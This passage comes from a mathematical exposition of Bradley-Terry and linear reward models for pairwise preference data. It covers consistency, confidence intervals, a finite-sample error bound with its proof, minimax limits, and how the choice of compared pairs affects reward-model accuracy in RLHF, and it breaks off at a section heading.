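The matrix F(θ) is the downward curvature of ℓ at θ, and F(θ*) is also the covariance matrix of the gradient s of ℓ at θ*. Since the features are bounded, pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) lies between some positive constant and ¼, so F(θ*) grows in every direction exactly when nΣ_D does.

The points θ for which (θ − θ*)ᵀF(θ*)(θ − θ*) = c² form an ellipsoid centred at θ*. As information accumulates, the ellipsoid shrinks towards θ*, and eventually the curvature of ℓ anywhere inside it is at least half the curvature at the centre. On the surface, ℓ then exceeds its value at the centre by at most c‖F(θ*)^(−1/2)s‖ − c²/4. The squared norm has expectation d, so this bound is negative with probability at least 1 − 16d/c². When it is negative, ℓ is lower everywhere on the surface than at the centre, and because ℓ is concave, its maximum lies inside. If c grows, but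 slowly enough that the ellipsoid keeps shrinking, the probability that the MLE exists and lies close to θ* therefore approaches 1.

Fahrmeir and Kaufmann (1985), in *Consistency and Asymptotic Normality of the Maximum Likelihood Estimator*, treat generalized linear models, a family that includes logistic regression. For almost sure convergence, which is stronger than the convergence in probability described above, they also require the smallest eigenvalue of the information to grow at least as fast as the largest eigenvalue raised to some power slightly above one half. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. If the collector asks about B and C only at questions 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, the condition fails. The estimate of θ₁ still converges almost surely, because it depends only on the independent answers about B and C, and their number grows without limit, although there are only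 six in the first million questions.

### Confidence intervals for reward differences

Under the same conditions the MLE is *asymptotically normal*: in large samples its distribution is close to a normal distribution with mean θ* and covariance matrix F(θ*)⁻¹. To use this in practice, the analyst replaces θ* with the estimate θ̂. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the reward difference between alternatives a and b, with u = φ(a) − φ(b), is

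⟨θ̂, u⟩ ± 1.96 √(uᵀF(θ̂)⁻¹u).

In the earlier fit, B won three of ten comparisons with C, A won five of ten with B, and the estimate was (−0.85, 0). The information matrix is diagonal, with entries 10 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 2.1 and 10 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5. To compare D with B, a pair that nobody compared, we use u = (−1, 1). The estimated difference is 0.85, its variance is 1/2.1 + 1/2.5 = 0.876, and the interval runs from −0.99 to 2.68. The corresponding interval for the probability that people choose D over B runs from 27% to 94%. A hundred times as many comparisons would make the interval for the reward difference ten times narrower.

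D's lead over C is harder to establish. The true difference is 0.1, and only the comparisons of A with B provide information about it. About 1,540 of these comparisons would reduce the margin of error to 0.1.

The normal approximation fails near separation. Under separation, the information matrix at the weights a program prints is nearly zero in some direction, or in every direction in the complete separation example in *Computationally efficient likelihood inference in exponential families* (2018). The formula then gives an enormous interval, even though the answers contain information. *Likelihood Inference in Exponential Families and Directions of Recession* (Geyer, 2009) instead proposes a one-sided interval, which gives how close to infinity the parameter may be. In the opening example, such an interval is easy to find by hand. If C wins all five comparisons with B, we discard every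 θ₁ that gives this outcome a probability below 5%, which leaves the values with σ(−θ₁)⁵ ≥ 0.05, or θ₁ ≤ −0.20. So an error lowers the reward by at least 0.20 units, and the data give no upper limit on the reduction.

### When the number of alternatives grows

The theory so far covers models in which the number of weights stays fixed as answers accumulate. In the classical model, each new alternative adds a score to estimate, so the number of unknowns grows with the data. Fang and colleagues point out that the usual large-sample theory doesn't directly apply in that case.

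Simons and Yao (1999) proved the first results of this type, for a design in which people compare every pair of N alternatives a fixed number of times. One comparison per pair is enough, because each alternative has N − 1 opponents and the information about its score grows with N. If all the scores stay within a fixed range, the largest error among the estimates shrinks at the rate √(log N / N), and the individual estimates are asymptotically normal. Later results require fewer pairs. Fang and colleagues report that if pairs are included at random with equal probability, a probability of order log N / N is enough for the largest error to vanish. At that order, a random graph is only just connected, and each alternative has on the order of log N opponents.

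Many of these results assume that winning probabilities stay away from 0 and 1. Bong and Rinaldo drop this assumption, since in large pools, such as the players of an online game, the best may be vastly better than the worst. For free scores on any connected graph, they prove that Ford's condition fails with probability at most 2/√N if

λ₂ ≥ 2 log N / n,

where λ₂ is the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of F(θ*)/n. Both sparse connections and lopsided comparisons reduce λ₂, because a pair with reward difference Δ enters the information matrix with the weight σ(Δ)σ(−Δ), which is 0.25 for equal rewards and about 0.00005 for a difference of 10. If people compare every pair among 100 alternatives once, the condition holds whenever the best and worst rewards differ by no more than about 2.17. The guarantee is modest at this size, since 2/√100 is 0.2. For 10,000 alternatives it is 0.02.

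Large reward differences also complicate error bounds. They make the log-likelihood nearly flat, so the usual proofs, which need a minimum curvature, fail. Bong and Rinaldo measure an error t in a score by √(|t| + 1) − 1, which behaves like |t|/2 for small errors and like √|t| for large ones. The expected loss in log-likelihood is at least quadratic in the errors measured this way. Their bound depends on the reward differences between alternatives that people compared, which may be much smaller than the overall range. The sampling error in Li and colleagues' bound likewise depends mainly on the largest difference within a compared pair. Comparing alternatives of similar quality therefore helps when quality varies widely, provided the comparisons still form a well-connected graph.

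Recent models combine free scores with features. *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates* (Yan, 2025) models the log-odds as the difference between two free scores plus a weighted sum of features of the comparison, such as which team plays at home. In Yan's simulation with one game per pair, the largest error in the scores did not fall as the number of teams grew if the fit ignored the home advantage. If the fit includes this feature, and under conditions on the reward range and the features, the MLE exists with probability approaching 1 and all its errors go to zero. As in other models with free scores, the features must vary between comparisons in a way that the scores cannot reproduce.

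The feature weights converge at the rate 1/N, and the scores converge more slowly, at 1/√N. Because so many imprecise scores enter the same fit, they bias the estimated weights by an amount comparable to the weights' standard error. Econometricians call this the *incidental parameter problem*. As a result, an ordinary confidence interval for a weight is off-centre even in large samples. Yan estimates the bias from the fitted model and subtracts it. The scores don't need this correction.

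Song, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Semiparametric analysis for paired comparisons with covariates*, also drop the logistic formula and leave the noise distribution unspecified. They replace maximum likelihood with a least-squares method and prove consistency and asymptotic normality as the number of items grows. They need at least one continuous feature with a positive weight, and its values must range widely enough to outweigh everything else that affects the choice. The two yes-or-no features of the running example don't meet this requirement.

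All of these models are linear in whatever features they include. They differ in whether an additional alternative adds an unknown:

| Model | Unknowns for N alternatives | Added by one more alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Linear reward model | d weights | none |
| Classical Bradley-Terry, as in Bong and Rinaldo and Li and colleagues | N − 1 scores | one score |
| Yan | N − 1 scores and the feature weights | one score |
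| Song and colleagues | N − 1 scores, the feature weights and the noise distribution | one score |

This difference matters for language models because free scores cannot converge when each response appears in only one comparison, however many prompts there are. In a linear reward model, every comparison adds to the same matrix nΣ_D, and the condition for consistency does not depend on the number of distinct responses. However, that condition assumes that d stays fixed as n grows, and Candès and Sur show that separation can become almost certain when there are many features relative to the number of comparisons. A reward head with 4,096 weights fitted to 10,000 comparisons has fewer than three comparisons per weight.

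## The finite-sample error bound and its proof

Consistency means that the estimate approaches the true weights as comparisons accumulate, but it doesn't limit how far off the estimate may be after, say, 10,000 comparisons. Lemma 3.1 of Zhu and colleagues gives an error bound for any number of comparisons. The bound applies to the weights that maximise the likelihood within a known limit on their length, so an estimate exists even if the answers separate.

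### The bound

Suppose every feature vector has length at most L, and the true weights θ* have length at most B. (This B is a number, unrelated to alternative B in the running example.) The analyst knows both limits and maximises the likelihood over weight vectors of length at most B. For any λ > 0 and any δ between 0 and 1, the estimate θ̂ then satisfies

‖θ̂ − θ*‖_(Σ_D + λI) ≤ C √[ (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n) + λB² ]

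with probability at least 1 − δ.

The left-hand side measures the error vector h = θ̂ − θ* through the matrix Σ_D + λI, where I is the identity matrix. Its square is

‖h‖²_λ = (1/n) Σᵢ ⟨h, xᵢ⟩² + λ‖h‖².

The average over comparisons is the squared data semi-norm, written ‖h‖²_D below. The term λ‖h‖² adds a small penalty for errors in every direction, including directions about which the comparisons provide no information.

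On the right-hand side, d is the number of weights, n is the number of comparisons and δ is the largest probability with which the bound may fail. With λ = 0, quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the bound. Greater confidence increases the bound only a little, because lowering δ from 5% to 0.1% raises log(1/δ) only from 3.0 to 6.9. The curvature constant γ is the smallest slope of the logistic function over the permitted reward differences. Where that slope is small, a change in reward barely changes how people answer, so the answers provide less information about the weights. C is a constant that doesn't depend on the data. Zhu and colleagues leave it unspecified, but the proof below gives 2√2.

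The bound includes the term λB² to account for λ‖h‖² on the left. Two weight vectors of length at most B can lie up to 2B apart, so λ‖h‖² can reach 4λB² whatever people answer. Zhu and colleagues suggest a λ of about (d + log(1/δ)) / (B²γ²n), which makes the bound's two terms equal, so the whole bound shrinks like 1/√n. If the comparisons determine every weight, the analyst can set λ to zero.

In the running example, with half the comparisons between A and B and half between B and C, both difference vectors have length 1. If the analyst limits the weights to a length of 2, no compared pair can differ in reward by more than 2, so γ = 1/(2 + e² + e⁻²), or about 0.105. For δ = 0.05 and λ = 0, the proof below bounds the semi-norm error by 34.3/√n. With 20 comparisons the bound is 7.7, which is useless because no two permitted weight vectors are more than 2.83 apart in this semi-norm. The estimate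 (−0.85, 0) from 20 comparisons in the first section had an error of 0.13. With 10,000 comparisons the bound is 0.34, while the normal approximation puts 95% of errors below about 0.05. The bound is several times too loose, but unlike the approximation it holds at every sample size and for all permitted true weights.

### From one score per alternative to arbitrary features

The lemma generalises Theorem 1 of Shah and colleagues, in which each alternative has its own score and d is the number of alternatives. Σ_D is then the *Laplacian* of the comparison graph, a matrix for which vᵀΣ_Dv adds up the squared differences (vⱼ − vₖ)² over all compared pairs, weighting each pair by its share of the comparisons. For logistic answers with noise level 1, the theorem bounds the probability that the squared semi-norm error of the MLE exceeds

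c t ζ²d / (γ²n)

by e⁻ᵗ, for every t ≥ 1. Here c is a constant and ζ is a second measure of how flat the choice curve becomes at the largest permitted reward difference. The theorem also covers other curves, such as the normal curve of the Thurstone model, an older relative of the Bradley-Terry model.

Zhu and colleagues allow any difference vectors. The proof still holds because it uses the graph only through Σ_D, and the number of alternatives does not appear in the bound. For a dataset with 100,000 different responses and 4,096 features, d = 4,096.

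With free scores and a connected graph, requiring the scores to sum to zero excludes every nonzero vector in the null space, so the bound holds with λ = 0. With general features, requiring the weights to sum to zero may not exclude all of these vectors, but adding λI with λ > 0 makes the matrix invertible in every case. Zhu and colleagues keep the sum-to-zero requirement, but they don't use it in their proof of the lemma.

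Zhu and colleagues' bound is also tighter. Shah and colleagues' theorem multiplies d by log(1/δ) when t = log(1/δ), while Zhu and colleagues add the two. For d = 4,096 and δ = 0.001, the product is about 28,300 and the sum about 4,103. The newer bound also lacks the factor ζ². For logistic answers ζ equals 1/(4γ), so the older bound on the squared error grows like 1/γ⁴ and the newer one like 1/γ².

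In both theorems, the bound on the semi-norm error depends on which pairs people compare only through γ. Shah and colleagues call this rate independent of the graph's topology. The semi-norm gives little weight to whatever the chosen pairs test poorly, so a poor choice of pairs does not raise the bound.

### Curvature of the loss

The proof follows Zhu and colleagues, with the constants worked out. (They write the loss as a sum but its second derivatives as an average, and omit a factor of ½, neither of which changes the form of the result.) Let f(θ) = −ℓ(θ)/n be the average loss per comparison. Its matrix of second derivatives is the Fisher information divided by n:

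∇²f(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ σ′(⟨θ, xᵢ⟩) xᵢxᵢᵀ, where σ′(t) = 1 / (2 + eᵗ + e⁻ᵗ).

The curvature depends only on the pairs and on θ, not on the answers yᵢ. The slope σ′ is ¼ at zero and falls towards zero on both sides.

The premise of bounded rewards enters here. Two feature vectors of length at most L differ by a vector of length at most 2L, so under any permitted weights a reward difference is at most 2LB in size. Every slope in the sum is therefore at least

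γ = 1 / (2 + e^(2LB) + e^(−2LB)),

and the curvature of f along h is at least γ‖h‖²_D. All points on the line from θ* to θ̂ are permitted weight vectors, so a second-order Taylor expansion gives

f(θ̂) ≥ f(θ*) + ⟨∇f(θ*), h⟩ + (γ/2)‖h‖²_D.

Zhu and colleagues state the lemma with LB, but their proof establishes it only with 2LB. This mismatch appears in both the March 2023 version and the February 2024 revision. Two other theorems in the same paper, one for nonlinear rewards and one for rankings of several responses, also give 2LB when applied to linear rewards and pairs. For L = √2 and B = 2, replacing LB with 2LB lowers γ from 0.053 to 0.0035 and makes the sampling part of the bound about 15 times larger. A finer argument might still prove the lemma with LB.

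An analyst can often use a better value than either, because the proof uses the slope only at the reward differences of compared pairs. In the example above, these differences are at most 2, so γ was 0.105.

This step also requires known, fixed features. If the reward is a nonlinear function of the weights, as when developers train the network together with its head, the second derivatives of the loss have extra terms. Zhu and colleagues prove a bound for that case, assuming limits on the reward's first and second derivatives. Their bound contains a term that is proportional to the limit on the second derivatives and does not shrink as n grows. They leave open how to remove this term.

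### Comparing the estimate with the true weights

The true weights have length at most B, so they are among the candidates over which θ̂ minimises the loss. Therefore f(θ̂) ≤ f(θ*), and the Taylor inequality becomes

(γ/2)‖h‖²_D ≤ −⟨∇f(θ*), h⟩.

The estimate can fit the answers better than the true weights do, but only because of chance patterns in the answers, and the gradient at θ* captures those patterns. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the right-hand side is at most G‖h‖_λ, where

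G² = ∇f(θ*)ᵀ (Σ_D + λI)⁻¹ ∇f(θ*).

If the analyst has set B too low, θ* is not a candidate and this step fails. Zhu and colleagues note that the argument still holds if an optimiser stops with a loss slightly above the minimum, with the excess added to the right-hand side.

### Concentration of the gradient

The gradient at the true weights is

∇f(θ*) = −(1/n) Σᵢ εᵢxᵢ, where εᵢ = yᵢ − σ(⟨θ*, xᵢ⟩).

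Each εᵢ is the gap between an answer and its true probability. If rewards are linear and answers logistic, every εᵢ has mean zero. Without those premises, there may be no weight vector for which this is true. Substituting the gradient into G² gives a quadratic form in the errors:

G² = Σᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ εᵢεⱼ, where Mᵢⱼ = xᵢᵀ(Σ_D + λI)⁻¹xⱼ / n².

Its expected value is easy to bound. Independent errors with mean zero satisfy E[εᵢεⱼ] = 0 for i ≠ j, which leaves only the diagonal terms. The variance of εᵢ is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), where pᵢ is the true probability of the answer yᵢ = 1, and this is at most ¼. If μ₁, …, μ_d are the eigenvalues of Σ_D, the diagonal entries of M add up to

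(1/n) Σⱼ μⱼ / (μⱼ + λ) ≤ d/n.

So the expected value of G² is at most d/(4n). The number of weights enters the bound here because each independent direction contributes at most 1/(4n).

Markov's inequality would already give G² ≤ d/(4nδ) with probability at least 1 − δ. To replace the factor 1/δ with a logarithm, Zhu and colleagues use a result from *A tail inequality for quadratic forms of subgaussian random vectors* by Hsu, Kakade and Zhang (2012). It requires that for all fixed numbers a₁, …, aₙ, the sum of the aᵢεᵢ has tails no heavier than those of a normal variable. Each εᵢ lies in an interval of width 1, so Hoeffding's lemma and independence give

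E[exp(Σᵢ aᵢεᵢ)] = Πᵢ E[exp(aᵢεᵢ)] ≤ exp(Σᵢ aᵢ²/8).

The largest eigenvalue of M is at most 1/n, and the trace of M² is at most d/n². With these values the tail inequality yields, with probability at least 1 − δ,

G² ≤ [ d + 2√(d log(1/δ)) + 2 log(1/δ) ] / (4n) ≤ [ 2d + 3 log(1/δ) ] / (4n).

This is the only step that involves chance, and it requires independent labels and pairs fixed in advance. If someone entered every answer twice, the matching errors would no longer cancel on average, and the expected value of G² would double for the same n. The pairs must be fixed because the calculation treats M as a constant and assumes that every εᵢ has mean zero given the list of pairs. The collector from the first section repeats the comparison of B with C only if B wins it, so a list that includes the repeat shows that B won the first time, and ε₁ is then 0.731 with certainty. Bounds for pairs chosen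 in response to earlier answers need a different inequality, for sums called martingales.

The proof allows some dependence between answers. Developers often ask annotators to rank K responses and then split each ranking into K(K − 1)/2 pairs. Answers from one ranking are dependent, since someone who places a above b and b above c must also place a above c. Zhu and colleagues treat each ranking as one independent draw and get a bound of the same form, where n is the number of rankings instead of pairs. They assume that the rankings follow the Plackett-Luce model, which extends the Bradley-Terry model to more than two options.

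### Solving for the error

The remaining step is algebra. Since ‖h‖²_D = ‖h‖²_λ − λ‖h‖² and ‖h‖ ≤ 2B, the inequality (γ/2)‖h‖²_D ≤ G‖h‖_λ implies

‖h‖²_λ ≤ (2G/γ)‖h‖_λ + 4λB².

The product (2G/γ)‖h‖_λ is at most ½‖h‖²_λ + 2G²/γ². Moving half of ‖h‖²_λ to the left-hand side, doubling and inserting the bound on G² gives

‖h‖²_λ ≤ 4G²/γ² + 8λB² ≤ [ 2d + 3 log(1/δ) ] / (γ²n) + 8λB².

The right-hand side is at most 8 times the expression under the root in the lemma, which proves the lemma with C = 2√2.

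For the data semi-norm alone, the analyst doesn't need λ at all. The gradient is a weighted sum of difference vectors, so the whole argument can take place within their span, where Σ_D is invertible. With λ = 0 the inequality reduces to ‖h‖_D ≤ 2G/γ, and therefore

‖h‖²_D ≤ [ 2d + 3 log(1/δ) ] / (γ²n).

If the difference vectors span fewer than d dimensions, that smaller number replaces d. This is the form behind the figure of 34.3/√n.

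The bound is conservative largely because of the factor γ². The proof combines the smallest possible curvature, γ, with the largest possible noise variance, ¼. But both depend on the same products pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), so a comparison with a lopsided outcome has low curvature but also little noise. The large-sample normal approximation accounts for this and gives an expected squared error of at most d/(γn).

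### Other measures of error

Suppose the proof shows that ‖h‖_D ≤ R. An analyst usually wants to know a different quantity, such as the error in the weights or in the predicted preference between two particular responses.

For the weights, let μ be the smallest eigenvalue of Σ_D. Then ‖h‖²_D ≥ μ‖h‖², so the Euclidean error satisfies

‖h‖ ≤ R / √μ.

Shah and colleagues use the second-smallest eigenvalue in their version, because the smallest eigenvalue of a Laplacian is always zero. Converting to a Euclidean bound can make the bound much looser when there are many features. The eigenvalues of Σ_D add up to the average squared length of the difference vectors, which is at most 4L², so the smallest of the d eigenvalues is at most 4L²/d. For L = 1 and 4,096 features, the Euclidean bound is at least 32 times R, even with the best possible choice of pairs.

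For the reward difference between alternatives a and b, let u = φ(a) − φ(b). The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

|⟨h, u⟩| ≤ R √(uᵀΣ_D⁻¹u).

The square root is smaller when the comparisons cover u better. If a fraction w of all comparisons are between a and b, it is at most 1/√w, so the error is at most 10R for a pair that receives 1% of the comparisons. If Σ_D has a null space, the formula still works for any u in the span of the difference vectors, with a pseudoinverse in place of the inverse. The data provide no bound for u outside the span.

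These inequalities hold for all pairs of alternatives at once, because they follow from the single event ‖h‖_D ≤ R. An analyst can therefore choose a pair after seeing the estimates and still rely on the bound for that pair. By contrast, each confidence interval in the previous section covers one reward difference chosen in advance.

For predicted probabilities, the slope of the logistic function is never more than ¼, so

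|σ(⟨θ̂, u⟩) − σ(⟨θ*, u⟩)| ≤ ¼ |⟨h, u⟩|.

The root-mean-square error in the probabilities over the compared pairs is at most R/4. If new people answer the same list of questions, the expected Bradley-Terry loss of the estimate exceeds that of the true weights by at most R²/8 per answer. The semi-norm is therefore a natural measure for predicting more answers of the kind already collected, as Shah and colleagues point out.

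Accurate probabilities do not guarantee accurate rewards. Reward differences of 5 and 7 correspond to probabilities of 0.993 and 0.999, so an error of 2 in the reward difference changes the predicted probability by only 0.006. Converting a probability error back into a reward-difference error can multiply it by as much as 1/γ.

The next table compares two ways of allocating 10,000 comparisons in the running example. The balanced design compares A with B and B with C 5,000 times each. The lopsided design, which Zhu and colleagues use to construct a counterexample, compares A with B 9,999 times and B with C once. R is 0.34 for both.

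| Error | Balanced design | Lopsided design |
|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square error in the probabilities of compared pairs | 0.25R | 0.25R |
| Reward of D minus reward of C | 1.41R | 1.00R |
| Reward of D minus reward of B | 2R | 100R |
| Probability that people prefer D to B | 0.5R | 25R |
| Both weights, Euclidean error | 1.41R | 100R |

In the balanced design, the bound on the error in D's lead over B is 0.69, and the bound on the error in the corresponding probability is 0.17. In the lopsided design, these bounds are 34 and 8.6. Since a probability can't be wrong by more than 1, the bound of 8.6 is uninformative.

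### Large errors in poorly tested directions

The lopsided design also shows that an estimate can have a small semi-norm error and still be badly wrong. Only the single comparison of B with C provides information about θ₁, the effect of a factual error, whose true value is −1. With the length of the weight vector limited to 2, the estimate of θ₁ is about −2 if C wins and about 2 if B wins, which happens with probability 0.269. The estimate is therefore off by about 1 if C wins and about 3 if B wins, and in the second case a factual error raises the estimated reward.

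The semi-norm barely registers this. For n comparisons,

‖h‖²_D = (1/n) h₁² + ((n − 1)/n) h₂².

With n = 10,000, an error of 3 in θ₁ contributes 3/√10,000, or 0.03. The typical error in θ₂ is 0.02, so the semi-norm error is about 0.036. This error goes to zero as n grows, although the error in θ₁ stays the same. Zhu and colleagues simulated their version of this design with between 10 and 500 comparisons, repeating each sample size 100 times. The semi-norm error of the MLE fell with sample size, as expected.

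If no comparison tests a direction, an error in it adds nothing to the semi-norm. The version of the lemma with λ > 0 does count such errors, but it cannot limit them usefully. For a unit vector v in the null space, the lemma gives

|⟨h, v⟩| ≤ C √[ (d + log(1/δ)) / (λγ²n) + B² ],

which is always more than CB. The estimate and the true weights may lie at opposite ends of the permitted range along v, a distance of 2B apart, so no valid proof could make C smaller than 2. The resulting bound is never tighter than the limit of 2B that the analyst assumed at the start.

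Between these extremes, the guarantee depends on how much information has accumulated in a direction. If v is a unit eigenvector of Σ_D with eigenvalue μ, the sum of ⟨v, xᵢ⟩² over all comparisons is nμ, and the bound on the error along v is

√[ 2d + 3 log(1/δ) ] / (γ√(nμ)).

The total number of comparisons affects this bound only through nμ, which must also grow without limit for the estimate to be consistent. In the running example, with δ = 0.05 and weights of length at most 2, the bound falls below the assumed limit of 4 once nμ exceeds about 74. Each comparison of B with C adds 1 to nμ in the direction of θ₁, so the balanced design reaches 74 after about 150 comparisons in total. In the lopsided design, nμ stays at 1 however many comparisons are made.

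## How many comparisons are needed, and of which pairs

As proved in the previous section, the squared semi-norm error of the MLE is at most a constant times d/(γ²n). No method beats the order d/n, so a better estimator can improve only the constant. Choosing better pairs can do much more to reduce the number of comparisons needed for the same accuracy.

### A limit for every estimator

A *minimax lower bound* is a value that every estimator's expected error reaches or exceeds for some permitted θ*. For the classical model, in which d is the number of alternatives, Shah and colleagues prove a lower bound of order d/n on the expected squared semi-norm error. The MLE matches this bound up to constants that depend on the range of the rewards.

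An example with two candidate weights shows why. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether the weight of an illustration is 0 or 0.1, and people have compared A with B 100 times. A wins each comparison with probability 0.5 if the weight is 0 and 0.525 if it is 0.1. The *Kullback-Leibler divergence* measures how well data can distinguish the two cases. For n logistic answers, it is at most n/8 times the squared semi-norm distance between the two weight vectors, which is 100 × 0.01 / 8 = 0.125 here. By a standard inequality, any rule for choosing between the two weights is then wrong at least 37.5% of the time when one of them is the true weight.

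With d weights, many more candidates can be mistaken for one another. To construct them, the proof selects a set of strings of d zeros and ones in which every two differ in at least a fixed fraction of their positions. The size of this set can grow exponentially with d. The proof then matches each position to an eigenvector of Σ_D and divides the entry there by the square root of that eigenvector's eigenvalue. The resulting weight vectors differ more in the directions that the comparisons test poorly, so any two are about the same semi-norm distance δ apart.

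The divergence between the datasets that two of these vectors produce is at most nδ²/8. Fano's inequality implies that no estimator can reliably pick the true vector out of M candidates unless this divergence is at least of order log M, which here is proportional to d. If δ² is a small enough constant times d/n, the datasets are too similar, and any estimator will often land nearer to a wrong candidate than to the right one. Its squared error is then of order δ², and so of order d/n.

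The argument holds only if there are enough comparisons for all the candidates to fit within the permitted reward range. It depends on the pairs only through Σ_D, so it also works for a linear reward model, where d is the number of features.

The constants are much less certain than the order. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014), an earlier version of the same work, gives explicit constants for the Bradley-Terry model. If all scores lie between −1 and 1, the smallest achievable worst-case error is between 0.001d/n and about 124d/n. Under the large-sample normal approximation, the expected error of the MLE is between roughly 4d/n, when all rewards are equal, and 9.5d/n. This narrower range is more useful for planning a study, so the sample sizes below rely on the normal approximation.

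### Graph designs for free scores

Because the semi-norm hides differences between designs, we need to compare them by the errors in the scores themselves.

Let λ₂ be the second-smallest eigenvalue of Σ_D, which for free scores is the Laplacian of the comparison graph. It is the smallest average squared score difference over the compared pairs, among all score vectors that sum to zero and have length 1. When λ₂ is small, the scores could be wrong in a pattern that barely changes the differences between compared alternatives, so the comparisons provide little information about that error. Shah and colleagues show that the expected squared Euclidean error of the MLE is at most of order d/(λ₂n). The eigenvalues sum to 2, so λ₂ can't exceed 2/(d − 1), and this bound is at best of order d²/n. A separate lower bound shows that no graph can improve on that order.

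Comparing every pair equally often achieves a worst-case error of d²/n. A star, in which one alternative meets all the others, and an *expander*, a sparse graph without bottlenecks, achieve the same. The error is larger for a path, in which each alternative meets only its neighbours in some order, and for a barbell, two fully compared halves joined by a single pair. The bounds place it between d³/n and d⁴/n for these two graphs, and between d²/n and d³/n for a two-dimensional grid.

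For 100 alternatives of nearly equal quality, the normal approximation gives a total squared error of 4/n times the sum of the reciprocals of the nonzero eigenvalues. The last column of the table shows how many comparisons bring the root-mean-square error of the scores down to 0.1.

| Design | Order of the worst-case squared error | Comparisons needed for 100 alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair | d²/n | 19,600 |
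| Random graph with six opponents each (an expander) | d²/n | about 25,000 |
| Star | d²/n | 38,800 |
| Barbell | between d³/n and d⁴/n | 274,000 |
| Path | between d³/n and d⁴/n | 660,000 |

If 100 alternatives are arranged in a path and each is compared only with its neighbors, the estimated difference between the first and last is the sum of 99 separately estimated differences, and their errors accumulate. With 19,600 comparisons in total, the standard error of that difference is 1.41, but it is 0.14 if every pair is compared equally often.

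The barbell's problem is different and comes mostly from dividing the comparisons equally among its pairs. Only one of its 2,451 pairs links the two halves, so even 274,000 comparisons include just 112 of that pair. Giving the linking pair 5.6% of the comparisons would cut the requirement to about 32,300, fewer than the star needs. For a path, even the best division reduces the requirement by only about 7%.

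The sum of reciprocal eigenvalues grows like d³ for both the path and the barbell, which matches the lower end of the range in the table. Shah and colleagues conjecture that this sum determines the worst-case error for every graph, but they prove it only for a model in which people report numerical differences with normally distributed noise.

The expander is the practical choice when only a small number of comparisons can be made. Comparing every pair of 100 alternatives even once takes 4,950 comparisons, while the random graph in the table has only 300 pairs. The star can need many more comparisons than its order suggests, because every comparison involves the same alternative. If that alternative is better than all the others by 3 units of reward, it wins about 95% of the time, and the star needs about 5.5 times as many comparisons. As noted earlier, the star also depends heavily on the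 Bradley-Terry formula.

Even when the total error is small, one alternative's score can be far off, which matters for a ranking. Fang and colleagues survey bounds on the largest error in any score. A 2024 bound depends on the largest number of opponents that any alternative has and on the *Cheeger constant*, which is small if some group of alternatives has few comparisons with the rest, relative to the number the group takes part in. One drawback they point out is that this constant can fall when pairs are added to the graph. For instance, extra comparisons within each half of a barbell graph lower the constant, even though they can only add information.

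### Simulations and a crowdsourcing experiment

Shah and colleagues simulated these designs under the Thurstone model. They generated the true scores in six ways, four of which used the construction from the lower-bound proof, with one version each for the path, the barbell, the complete graph and the star. Averaged over 40 trials per setting, the error was lowest for the complete graph, where every pair is compared, and the star, and highest for the path and the barbell. The error for the complete graph and the star stayed on the order of d²/n even with the scores designed to be hardest for them.

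They also tested five designs on Amazon Mechanical Turk: a path, a barbell, a grid, an expander and the complete graph. In three experiments, workers judged the areas of circles, the ages of people in photographs, or the distances between American cities. Each experiment had 140 workers, or about 28 per design, and each estimate combined the answers of five randomly chosen workers. The complete graph performed best and the path worst, broadly as the theory predicts. This is encouraging because the workers' errors need not follow the Thurstone model exactly. However, the researchers warn that the designs can rank differently if the model is wrong, and they left that question to later work.

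Changing the form of the question affects the constants in the error but not its order. If people choose the best of m options instead of the better of two, the smallest worst-case Euclidean error is still of order d²/n for fixed m. The rate is also the same if people give numerical scores and the analyst divides the questions evenly among the alternatives. The better form depends on how noisy each kind of answer is. In the experiment on distances, five workers' comparisons gave a squared error per item of 0.168, against 0.330 for five workers' scores. For counting spelling mistakes, where the two kinds of answer were almost equally noisy, the errors were 0.358 for comparisons and 0.350 for scores.

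### What shared features save

In a linear reward model, d is the number of features rather than the number of alternatives, so estimation can require far fewer comparisons. When rewards are nearly equal, the expected squared semi-norm error of the MLE is about 4d/n, so a root-mean-square error of 0.1 in the reward differences of the compared pairs requires about 400 comparisons per unknown. For 100 responses described by the two features of the running example, that is about 800 comparisons, whereas fitting free scores to the same responses would require about 39,600. For 1,000 responses, the linear model would still require about 800 comparisons, and free scores would require about 400,000.

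A reward head on a language model saves fewer comparisons because it has many features. With 4,096 weights, it needs about 1.6 million comparisons for the same accuracy. *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Scheid, Boursier and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual number of labelled pairs as between 1,000 and 100,000. Even with 100,000 pairs, the root-mean-square error would be about 0.40, enough to turn an even choice into a predicted 60% preference. A developer can do better only by using more than the likelihood, for example a penalty that reflects a justified belief that most weights are small.

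Features also change which designs are good. For the Euclidean error in the weights, the smallest eigenvalue of Σ_D replaces λ₂, and it depends on the difference vectors instead of the graph. Suppose we put a large number of responses in random order and compare only neighbours. These comparisons form a path, which is the worst design in the table when the scores are free. With a modest number of features, however, the path is about as good as random pairing, because neighbours differ in their features just as randomly chosen pairs would. If we instead sort the responses so that neighbours are similar, the difference vectors become short and each answer provides little information.

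When alternatives are expensive, it is useful to reuse a small set of them in many pairs. For example, 80 images yield 3,160 pairs. Kadıoğlu, Tian and colleagues (2021), in *On the Sample Complexity of Rank Regression from Pairwise Comparisons*, cite a study that used comparisons among 80 images to train a network with 5.9 million parameters. They point out that many theorems assume independent difference vectors, an assumption that fails when two pairs share an alternative.

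Their own theorem allows this sharing. It assumes that the features of the alternatives are normally distributed and that the pairs are chosen at random. On the order of d/ε² alternatives and dN/ε² comparisons are then enough to estimate the weights to within ε, up to an unknown scale factor, where N is the number of alternatives and both figures omit logarithmic factors. Their estimator averages the difference vectors, reversing the sign whenever the second alternative won, and corrects for the covariance of the features. Because it uses the normality of the features, it doesn't require the curve that turns reward differences into probabilities.

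This requirement is much larger than those above because of the factor N. That many comparisons are sufficient for that estimator, but other methods may need fewer. An analyst who conditions on the features and the list of pairs can still apply the bounds for fixed designs, even when pairs share alternatives. In that setting, d + 1 alternatives can be enough to estimate all d weights, provided that their difference vectors span the space. More alternatives still help because they make the compared pairs more likely to resemble the ones the analyst will later need to judge.

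### Sample sizes in the running example

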